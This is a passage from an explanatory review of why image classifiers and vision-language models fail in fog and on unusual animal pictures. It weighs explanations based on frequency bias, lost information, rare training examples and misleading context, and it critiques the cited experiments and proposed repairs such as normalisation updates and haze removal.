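One likely reason is that frequency strengths don't show whether a change strengthens or weakens the patterns already in the picture. In the four-pixel example, fog raises the average by 0.25, takes 0.1 from the slow pattern and takes 0.05 from the fast one. Noise of the same strengths could instead add to the two patterns. The row would then become 0.7, 1.0, 0.1 and 0.4, and its contrast would rise by half, whereas fog cut it by half. Random noise sometimes strengthens a pattern and sometimes weakens it, but fog weakens all of them. Training a network on fog noise therefore exposes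 it to blotchy pictures but to hardly any faint ones.

Yin and colleagues suggest a different reason. Most of a natural image's energy is in its low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy, but not low ones. To support this, they trained and tested networks on heavily filtered ImageNet pictures. Accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. Networks still classified over 30 percent of pictures correctly when so many high frequencies were gone that people saw only blobs of colour.

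This supports the idea that networks struggle without low frequencies, but it doesn't fully explain the fog-noise result. A network that had only failed to ignore the noise should have been about as good in fog as before, and this one became much worse. Perhaps the noise hid the faint, broad shading that the ordinary network used in fog, so the new network learned to rely on something else, though nobody has tested this.

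### Networks with a chosen frequency bias

A different kind of low-frequency training does help. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, briefly retrained a network on pictures with randomly altered contrast. The network became more accurate on pictures with fog, frost or altered brightness, and its error rate on undamaged pictures stayed at 11.8 percent. They present this as evidence against the view that low-frequency training doesn't carry over to fog.

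Contrast changes and fog noise are both low-frequency, but only contrast changes make a picture fainter, as fog does. The benefit may therefore come from training on something that resembles fog, whatever its frequency.

Saikia and colleagues then averaged the predictions of two networks, one trained on contrast changes and the other on noise and blur, so that each could cover the other's weakness. To make the second network less sensitive to grain in the picture, they also penalised large differences between neighbouring values in the output of its first layer. Since averaging any two networks tends to help, they compared this pair with two networks that had no such specialisation.

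| Test | Unspecialised pair | Specialised pair |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, all damage (error relative to AlexNet) | 51.9 | 47.9 |
| ImageNet-C, altered contrast | 46 | 35 |
| ImageNet-C, fog | 53 | 53 |
| Real road photographs, fog (error rate) | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| Real road photographs, snow (error rate) | 13.5% | 10.6% |

Specialisation helped overall but made no difference in ImageNet-C's fog, and the gain in real fog was small. When the networks had to locate objects in real fog as well as name them, the specialised pair did slightly worse than the other pair (average precision of 24.9 versus 25.4).

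Both pairs of networks had already trained on a broad mixture of altered pictures, and this training seems to matter more. A single network trained this way had an error rate of 19.4 percent in real fog, versus 26.3 percent with standard training. Yin and colleagues got a similar result with AutoAugment, an automatically chosen mixture of image changes, after removing its brightness and contrast settings. It raised accuracy in fog from 90.0 to 94.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 57.2 to 65.3 percent on ImageNet.

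Krishnamachari and colleagues controlled frequency bias more directly. They took the gradient of the network's error with respect to each pixel and used the Fourier transform to convert it into a gradient with respect to each frequency. P_k is the share of the gradient's total power at frequency k, so a network whose gradient has most of its power at small values of k is mainly sensitive to gradual variations across the image.

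By this measure, image classifiers do not all share the same frequency bias. Ordinary ImageNet networks are sensitive to a wide range of frequencies, especially those in the middle. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks are most sensitive to high frequencies, and networks trained on photographs of house numbers are most sensitive to low ones. Adversarial training shifted the sensitivity toward low frequencies for all three.

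They also added a penalty to the training error to shift this sensitivity on purpose. To make a network favour low frequencies in pictures N pixels high, for example, the total error is

L = L_CE + λ · Σ P_k, summed over k > N/6

where L_CE is the usual classification error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Other versions favour middle frequencies, high frequencies or all frequencies equally. The table shows accuracy in fog on the 25 ImageNet categories, where the ordinary network got 44.6 percent right.

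| Frequencies favoured | Weaker penalty (λ = 0.5) | Stronger penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43.5% | 46.7% |
| Middle | 53.1% | 39.6% |
| High | 51.1% | 41.8% |
| All equally | 59.7% | 40.5% |

The 59.7 percent is a large improvement, and without fog that network also did 3.9 points better than the ordinary one. Krishnamachari and colleagues conclude that a network needs to be sensitive to a broad range of frequencies to cope with weather. But with the stronger penalty the same method fell to 40.5 percent, below the ordinary network. Favouring low frequencies gave the worst of the four results under the weaker penalty, as the simple explanation predicts, but the best under the stronger one. If the test used all 1,250 validation photographs in these categories, the margin of error on each figure is about three points, which is too small to account for a swing of 19 points.

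The network that favoured low frequencies also classified far more foggy images correctly than the adversarially trained one, at least 43.5 percent compared with 13.7 percent, even though both were most sensitive to low frequencies. Most of the harm that adversarial training does in fog must therefore have some other cause, such as a need for strong contrast.

Guo and Ouyang (2020), in *Robust Learning with Frequency Domain Regularization*, let a network learn which frequencies to block in each layer. Accuracy on foggy CIFAR-10 images rose from 85.1 to 86.8 percent. They claim that the method reduces the weakness that adversarial training causes, but the entries for adversarial training in their comparison table are blank.

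### Transformers and models trained on web pictures

Most of these experiments used convolutional networks trained on one collection of photographs. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ordinary vision transformer was sensitive to middle and high frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also reports that an ordinary transformer relied more on middle frequencies than an adversarially trained one. In *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025), pixel attacks on three transformers worked mainly through low and middle frequencies. The last two results concern changes an attacker tuned to a network, so they don't measure the effect of fog.

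In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested how fog affects small networks trained to recognise materials and surfaces, including fabrics, types of ground and stained tissue under a microscope. The networks relied heavily on a few of the lowest frequencies, such as background shading, although finer detail was a better guide to the right answer. ImageNet-C's mildest fog cut their accuracy by as much as 70 percent. Removing the lowest frequencies from the training and test pictures improved accuracy in fog by up to 40 percent. A network trained on CIFAR-10 used a more balanced mix of frequencies and was much less affected by fog.

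Şirin and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies after adding the fog, which also took away some of the fog. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cleaner test pictures rather than better learning. Accuracy in fog also stayed well below accuracy on clear pictures, because fog disturbs fine detail too. The result is strongest for cloth and gravel, and may apply less to animals, which have outlines that cloth and gravel lack.

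Şirin and colleagues also tested three large pretrained models on the ground pictures by removing one narrow band of frequencies at a time. The four lowest bands accounted for 14, 8, 15 and 11 percent of CLIP's accuracy. The lowest bands each accounted for 3 percent or less of the accuracy of DINOv3, a model trained on pictures without captions. They suggest that captions favor broad descriptions of a scene, so training on them puts less pressure on CLIP to learn fine detail.

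Fog was one of the mildest corruptions for CLIP on ImageNet-C. It should have been among the worst if relying on low frequencies were enough to make a model fail in fog. However, the images in the two tests are very different, so CLIP may use different frequencies for animals than for gravel.

Bucarelli, Wani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Attention Acts as a Frequency Filter*, tested the explanation on vision-language models that answer questions. Such a model gives some parts of a picture more weight than others, depending on the question. Bucarelli and colleagues treated the map of these weights as an image and used the Fourier transform to calculate W(ω), the share of its strength at each frequency ω. They then calculated ΔF(ω), the power at each frequency of the difference between the clean and the damaged picture, and combined the two:

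overlap = Σ W(ω) · ΔF(ω)

A larger overlap should mean a larger change in the probability the model gives to the right answer. The test covered two sizes of Qwen3-VL on everyday photographs and computer-drawn shapes, with each picture damaged in 78 ways. The correlation between overlap and the size of the change was between 0.26 and 0.42, so overlap accounts for roughly 7 to 17 percent of the variation. The correlation was 0.34 for LLaVA-OneVision, a small model from another family.

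Even this modest correlation may overstate the role of frequency. ΔF grows with how much the picture changes overall, so the overlap is larger for heavy damage of any kind. A measure of only how much the picture had changed might do nearly as well. Bucarelli and colleagues also expected models to be less stable when their weights were concentrated in a few frequencies, but this held in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

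High-frequency damage had the smallest effect in three of the four Qwen3-VL tests. This counts against the common belief that vision models are most vulnerable to fine noise, though only about 4 percent of the cases were high-frequency. The frequency explanation thus has some support in current models, but Bucarelli and colleagues give no separate result for fog, so whether it explains these models' failures in fog remains largely untested.

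### Stretching, clothes and a second animal

Spatial frequency can at best explain the attributes that change contrast or add a veil, such as fog, haze and any mist an image generator draws for "humid". It does little to explain the other common words from the prompt search.

The strength of each frequency doesn't depend on where things are in the picture. If a cat moves sideways in front of a plain wall, pixels change but the strengths stay the same. A stretching cat has the same fur as a sitting one and an equally sharp outline, so the mix of frequencies may hardly differ even if the classifier's answer does. Similarly, a second cat adds more of the same patterns as the first.

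Saikia and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method doesn't cover changes of pose. In their test on ObjectNet, a collection of pictures of household objects in unusual positions and settings, the specialised pair still got 70.8 percent of the pictures wrong, compared with 72.3 percent for the unspecialised pair.

Clothes alter an image's frequencies by replacing the texture of fur with that of fabric, but a smooth raincoat and a coarse jumper alter them in opposite directions, so "wearing clothes" doesn't correspond to any particular frequency change. The analysis can also miss changes in colour. Bucarelli and colleagues converted pictures to greyscale before measuring the damage, so turning a brown horse into an equally bright green one would register as no change. Yet "green" was the most common word in the prompts that fooled ResNet-101.

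## Lost information, rare training examples and misleading context

Spatial frequency explains some of the errors with fog but very few of the errors with clothes or poses. Three other causes could explain the rest. Fog may remove detail that even a person would need to recognise the animal. The training pictures may contain too few foggy or clothed animals. Or the fog, the clothes or the background may lead the classifier to predict a different animal.

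### What each cause predicts

| Cause | People given the same picture | Training on more such pictures | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | Fail too | Helps little | No link to the attribute |
| Rare examples | Succeed | Helps a lot | No link to the attribute |
| Misleading context | Succeed | Helps if every animal appears with the attribute equally often | Lean towards animals that usually appear with it |

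Rare training examples and misleading context are easy to confuse, because training on images of horses in fog should reduce errors from both. Training on foggy images of cows alone would distinguish the two causes. If the classifier fails only because it was trained on too few foggy images, the cow images should also help it recognise horses in fog. If it fails because it associates fog with a particular animal, they should make it misclassify more horses in fog as cows.

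Context can mislead even a classifier that weighs its evidence sensibly. Suppose an animal's shape favours "horse" over "cow" by 3 to 1, and that 5 percent of the cows in the training photographs stood in fog but only 1 percent of the horses. Fog then multiplies the odds of "cow" by five:

odds of cow to horse = (1/3) × (5/1) = 5/3

The classifier now answers "cow". In thicker fog the shape might not favour either animal, and the odds in favour of "cow" would rise to 5 to 1. Lost information therefore gives context more influence, and a single mistake can result from both lost information and misleading context.

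### People at low contrast

The comparisons of people and classifiers below don't include fog, but one of them used pictures that are very close to it. Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, showed five people greyscale photographs at eight levels of contrast. Each photograph appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a patch of noise, and the viewer then picked one of 16 categories. To lower the contrast to a fraction c, the researchers changed each brightness J to

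I = cJ + (1 − c)/2

This is the fog equation for a scene at a single distance, with transmission c and fog brightness 0.5. Ten percent contrast therefore corresponds to an object at about 59 percent of the visibility range, and 1 percent contrast to an object at 118 percent.

| | Correct at full contrast | Correct at 1% contrast |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91–94% | about 6% (chance) |
| VGG-16 | 91–94% | 17.5% |
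| GoogLeNet | 91–94% | about 6% (chance) |
| AlexNet | 84% | about 6% (chance) |

Between these extremes, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, but VGG-16 didn't. The same group repeated the experiment with ResNet-152, VGG-19 and GoogLeNet in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). They found that people were only slightly ahead at low contrast but further ahead on noisy, blurred or rotated pictures.

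This is what we would expect from lost information. If real fog acted like an even loss of contrast, it would seldom produce a picture that people classify easily and a good network can't classify. But real fog is usually brighter than mid-grey and thickens with distance. Telling 16 broad categories apart also takes less detail than telling a cow from a horse. VGG-16's 17.5 percent shows, too, that a picture can contain information that people can't use, at least when they see it for only a fifth of a second.

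Fauzan and Surya's test with computer-generated fog also suggests that lost information contributes to the errors, since much of the models' loss of accuracy came as objects vanished from the pictures.

People keep a clearer lead with other kinds of damage. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, collected about 70,000 answers to damaged pictures from 7,718 people online. They used 14 kinds of damage, including frost and altered brightness. A fixed setting can affect two photographs very differently, since extra brightness may clarify a dark picture and wash out a bright one. They therefore graded each picture by visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the original's visible information survives:

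Δ = max(0, 1 − VIF)

Δ ranges from 0, for an untouched picture, to 1, when nothing useful remains. No model matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better than people at particular levels. Shen and colleagues also found a wider gap between models and people than ImageNet-C reveals, because its five fixed severities cover only part of the range.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *LAION-C*. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people on six deliberately artificial distortions, such as mosaics, stickers and checkerboards of light and dark. The best models equalled or beat the best people, even though people had up to 2.5 seconds to view each picture. The results probably differ partly because the models were newer and partly because people have a lifetime of practice with glare and frost but none with checkerboards. A comparison with AlexNet or VGG-16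 is therefore weak evidence of how current models compare with people in fog.

Lost information is a poor explanation for the failures with the other words from the prompt search, because a green cat in glasses or a stretching cat is still in full view. The ten volunteers' high ratings also suggest that most of the pictures they saw contained a recognisable animal.

### How often a scene occurs in the training data

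Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, measured how accuracy depends on the number of training examples. They listed 4,029 concepts from 27 test collections, such as "goldfish" and "abbey", and counted them in five collections of captioned pictures. A picture counted only if its caption contained the concept and a separate image-tagging program also detected it. For the CLIP models they tested, accuracy followed roughly

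accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(n)

where n is the number of matching training pictures and a and b are constants. Under this rule, if going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures adds eight points, the next eight points take another 90,000 pictures.

Models might be more accurate on common concepts because those concepts are easier to recognise, or because a large training collection contains near-copies of the test pictures. To check the second possibility, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a collection of 200 million and used models trained on the rest. Accuracy still rose with frequency, as it did in a test with entirely synthetic data. The researchers didn't add pictures of a rare concept to see whether accuracy rose, so frequency is a strong predictor of accuracy here but not a proven cause.

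The count also leaves out "foggy" and "humid", because it covers mainly nouns, along with some activities such as diving. Searching captions for these adjectives wouldn't give a reliable count either, because few people mention thin mist when they post a picture of their horse.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the collection could matter. ImageNet has about 1,300 horse pictures, according to Zhu and colleagues. If 1 percent of them were foggy, a network trained on ImageNet would have 13 examples of a horse in fog. If one in every thousand pictures in a web collection of 400 million showed a horse, and 1 percent of those were foggy, the collection would contain 4,000 examples, about 300 times as many.

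Combinations of attributes remain rare even on the web. If being green, wearing glasses, stretching, standing in fog and appearing in a pair each occurred independently in one animal picture in 100, all five would occur together in one picture in ten billion. A model could train on many examples of each attribute without seeing the combination, which may partly explain why CLIP did so badly on the searched pictures in the 2026 audit.

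Li and colleagues argue that ImageNet-C's distortions are no longer new to models trained on web pictures. They searched LAION, a very large web collection, for the names of the distortions and easily found similar pictures, including weather. They also used the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the averages and spreads of image features and is lower for more similar collections. The distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their own artificial distortions. These results support the general claim, but they did not count foggy pictures or measure the distance for fog separately from the other distortions.

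They also point out that models do much better on ImageNet-C than on the new distortions, as we would expect if models fail on distortions that are rare in their training data. This is weaker evidence, because they also made the new distortions harder, adjusting the strongest setting of each until either people or a standard transformer could only guess.

Zhu and colleagues attribute some of their uneven results to ImageNet's imbalance between animals. ImageNet has 148,418 dog pictures, 114 times as many as it has of horses, but they are spread across 118 categories. That is about 1,258 pictures per category, almost the same as for horses. The ImageNet-trained network also did worst on dogs with plain prompts, so a shortage of dog pictures can't be the reason.

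Fine-tuning on the more balanced Animals-10 collection didn't fix the failures. With random words, the failure rate fell for five animals and rose for the other five. A new search against the fine-tuned network succeeded about as often as before. This is evidence against a shortage of images of particular animals as the main cause. It doesn't test whether images with particular attributes are too rare, because a collection with equal numbers of cats and horses may still have few images of either animal in fog or wearing clothes.

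### Backgrounds, clothes and colours

The tests with plates on grass and with wildlife cameras at new sites showed that surroundings can cause errors. But the context explanation also predicts which wrong answers a classifier will give.

The clearest case of misleading context is an accessory with writing on it. The 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues included 1,000 photographs of objects in 100 categories, each with a misleading word attached. If a mug carries a label reading "dog", for example, the label suggests the answer "dog". They made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each answer. For CLIP, those regions shifted from the object to the writing.

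Nobody has published a similar check for fog. Zhu and colleagues print the wrong answers for a few example pictures but don't tally them, so readers can't tell whether horses in fog tended to be mistaken for cows or sheep.

Even a strong lean towards one answer wouldn't prove that context caused it. In the 2017 comparison with people, networks gave the same few answers to most pictures when the noise was heavy. At one noise level, AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92 percent of pictures and GoogLeNet for 86 percent, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 63 percent. These answers didn't match the most common training categories, and they varied with the network and the kind of damage. A classifier that called every foggy animal a sheep might be doing the same thing.

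Researchers could test the classifier on two control images, one of the misty field without the horse and one of the horse at the same low contrast against a plain wall. If the classifier labelled the empty field "sheep" but not the faint horse, the field would be the more likely cause of the error.

A network's prediction for an animal "wearing clothes" depends on the labels it can choose from. ImageNet's 1,000 categories include sweatshirts and sunglasses, so a network might label a cat in sunglasses "sunglasses". The test would count this as an error, even though there are sunglasses in the picture. A network that can choose only among ten animals might instead lean towards "dog", because people dress dogs more often than horses or chickens.

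None of the ten animals is normally green, so the colour doesn't obviously point a network limited to those names towards any of them. With ImageNet's full list, the network might label a green cat a lizard or a snake. Changing colour alone does surprisingly little damage, however. When Geirhos and colleagues replaced the colours in photographs with their opposites, networks and people did about equally well. Similarly, in the earlier recolouring experiment, a single random hue shift did far less harm than repeated tries.

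Changing shape and colour together seems to be worse. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (2020), people had a median accuracy of 73.8 percent on pictures with altered shapes and colours, compared with 52.4 percent for GoogLeNet, 47.6 for AlexNet and 46.4 for ResNet-50. The three networks had scored between 76 and 81 percent on unaltered pictures. The altered pictures still contained information that people could use, so lost information can't account for the whole drop. The averages combine both kinds of change, so they don't show how much of the harm came from colour.

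"Stretching" fits the rarity explanation better than the context one, because most photographed cats sit, lie or stand, and a stretch doesn't obviously suggest a different animal. The closest evidence in the comparisons with people is that their lead over classifiers is larger on rotated pictures. But rotation turns the whole photograph without changing the body's proportions, so it is only a loose substitute for an unusual pose.

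### Unusual features inside CLIP

Jia and colleagues also looked for causes inside the models. CLIP represents a picture at each layer as a list of numbers, which are hard to interpret because each one responds to many different things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that translates this list, v, into a longer list of features, f, most of which are zero for any one picture. It then tries to rebuild v from f. Training minimises

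L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where v̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to something recognisable, such as stripes or water.

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, most of the active features were strong and occurred with many categories. The searched pictures, ImageNet-A and the pictures with misleading words activated many more features that occurred in few pictures and few categories. Jia and colleagues conclude that unusual pictures make the model rely less on its reliable features and more on specialised ones, which leads to wrong answers.

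That may be true, but the analysis only describes a difference between collections. Some of the difference would probably appear even if CLIP made no mistakes. Jia and colleagues measure how many categories a feature occurs with by its label entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the share of a feature's active pictures that belong to category k. The entropy can reach almost 10 bits with 1,000 categories, but only about 3.3 with ten animals. Unless the entropy was rescaled, which the paper doesn't mention, features will tend to have lower entropy on the searched pictures because there are fewer categories.

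A specialised feature isn't necessarily harmful. One that is active only for squirrels would have an entropy of zero and would be very useful for recognising squirrels. To show that the unusual features cause errors, researchers would have to switch them off and check whether CLIP's wrong answers become right. A simpler first step would be to compare the searched pictures that CLIP gets right with those it gets wrong.

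In the audit, Jia and colleagues did intervene on CLIP's attention heads, small units in a transformer that each compute how strongly every patch of the picture should draw on the others. They switched off the heads one at a time and measured the change in accuracy. Certain heads responded strongly to the writing in pictures with misleading words. The researchers found no consistent pattern across heads for the searched pictures, and they suggest that these failures are spread throughout the model.

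This is reasonable evidence against a single faulty attention head. It doesn't rule out a small group, because if two heads carry the same misleading signal, switching off only one may change nothing. The result also gives little support to the paper's later recommendation to prune heads, at least for pictures like these.

The heat maps add a little evidence that misleading context contributes to the failures. On the pictures from the search, CLIP and BLIP2 relied on parts of the scene away from the animal, while SigLIP2 showed no clear shift in the examples examined. However, if the generator left the animal out of a picture, the heat map could only highlight other parts of the scene.

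### Repairs that leave the picture unchanged

If a classifier gets a foggy photograph right after retraining, the photograph must have contained enough information all along. (A few lucky guesses aside, since retraining can also turn a wrong guess into a right one.)

Geirhos and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 from scratch on each kind of image damage, including lowered contrast. Each network then beat people by a wide margin on the kind of damage it had trained on. Lowered contrast follows the fog equation for a single distance, so training on it is close to training on computed fog. The result supports the idea that networks fail on pictures with low but some remaining contrast partly because such pictures are rare in training. Dodge and Karam had earlier fine-tuned existing networks on blur and noise in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*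 (2017). Those networks improved but stayed well below people.

The benefit often did not carry over to other kinds of distortion. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, did no better than guessing when every pixel was changed slightly at random, although the two kinds of noise look much alike to people. Even networks trained on eight kinds of picture at once got 11 to 14 percent right on the kind of noise left out of their training, while a network trained on that noise got more than 70 percent right. Training on computer-generated fog might therefore help little on a real misty morning, when the fog is patchy and the horse's coat is wet.

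People don't seem to need such specific practice. The 2017 comparison included pictures that a program had scrambled in ways nobody sees in daily life. At one intermediate level of scrambling, people got 75.3 percent right, while the networks averaged 38.3 percent. The rarity of such pictures in training may explain why those networks failed, but it doesn't explain how people managed without examples.

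*Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses* reports that training on artificial noise helped networks somewhat with other distortions, including visual noise in real scenes. But training on noise matched to fog's spatial frequencies made a network perform worse in fog, so the kind of noise matters.

The best evidence on real fog comes from Saikia and colleagues' test on road photographs, in which training on a broad mixture of altered pictures removed about a quarter of a network's errors in fog. The test photographs were the same with and without this training, so lost information can't have caused the errors it removed. Some of the gain may reflect a better network overall rather than better handling of fog. Yin and colleagues' automatically chosen mixture also helped in computer-generated fog. These results favour a broad version of the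 rarity explanation, in which networks need more varied training pictures but not necessarily more foggy ones.

### Correcting for brightness and contrast

Another repair corrects the averages and spreads that a network uses to adjust for brightness and contrast, without training it on new examples. Many convolutional networks, including ResNets, subtract an average from the numbers in each layer and divide the result by the numbers' typical spread. They store these values during training, when most of the photographs are clear, so the values may not suit a foggy one.

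In the four-pixel row from the discussion of spatial frequency, fog raises the average from 0.3 to 0.55 and halves the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from 0.22 to 0.11.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear row, normalised | 0.4 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Foggy row, using the clear row's figures | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Foggy row, using its own figures | 0.4 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −0.4 |

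With the old figures, all four numbers are positive and the differences between them have halved. With updated figures, the foggy row is identical to the clear one. Operators can update a network's stored figures from a batch of unlabelled foggy pictures. If accuracy then rose, the cause would be a mismatch between the foggy pictures and the training pictures, and lost information and misleading context would be less likely explanations for the errors the update fixed.

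Real fog would limit the improvement because the horse and the hill behind it lose different shares of their contrast, so a single average and spread can't correct both. The human visual system adjusts to contrast locally. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* suggests building a similar mechanism, called contrast gain control, into networks.

*Empirical Advocacy of Bio-inspired Models for Robust Image Recognition* (2022) tested networks with parts modelled on the retina, on the first stages of visual processing in the brain, and on feedback between later and earlier stages. These networks did very well with computer-generated fog and altered contrast, which adversarially trained networks handled badly. The researchers attribute the feedback network's success in fog to its ability to reconstruct what is hidden. This suggests that a network's design matters as well as its training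 pictures, though the result doesn't extend to real fog.

### Removing the haze first

A program can also clean up the photograph before the classifier receives it. With known transmission and fog brightness, rearranging the fog equation gives the clear picture:

J = (I − A(1 − t)) / t

Dividing by the transmission t restores the contrast but also magnifies every error. An image file stores brightness in 255 steps, so rounding can shift each value by up to half a step. If we treat those steps as proportional to light, dividing by a transmission of 0.42 magnifies the rounding error to about 1.2 steps, which is too small to notice. At a transmission of 0.013, the error becomes about 38 steps and would hide most of the detail. Haze removal should therefore help in moderate fog but fail in the thickest fog.

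*CorrGAN* (2022) used a learned method instead of this formula. It trained one image-generating network to repair pictures with computed fog and another to repair pictures with altered brightness, using 250,000 training images. It then repaired test pictures that a classifier had got wrong. The classifier's accuracy on the repaired pictures was more than 10 percent higher than with Defense-GAN, an earlier repair method.

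The repair program had only the foggy picture, so it couldn't recover anything about the animal that the fog had completely erased. The gain suggests that the classifier had failed to use information that was still in the picture. However, such a program can also fill gaps with what animals usually look like, so it might turn a faint horse into a realistic cow.

The test also included only pictures that the classifier had already got wrong, so the repair couldn't make its score worse. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 foggy pictures right. A repair that fixes 30 of the 100 errors but makes 40 of the correct answers wrong would lower its accuracy from 90 to 89 percent, and this test would record only the 30 successes. A fair test would run the repair on every picture, including clear ones, and on photographs taken in real fog.
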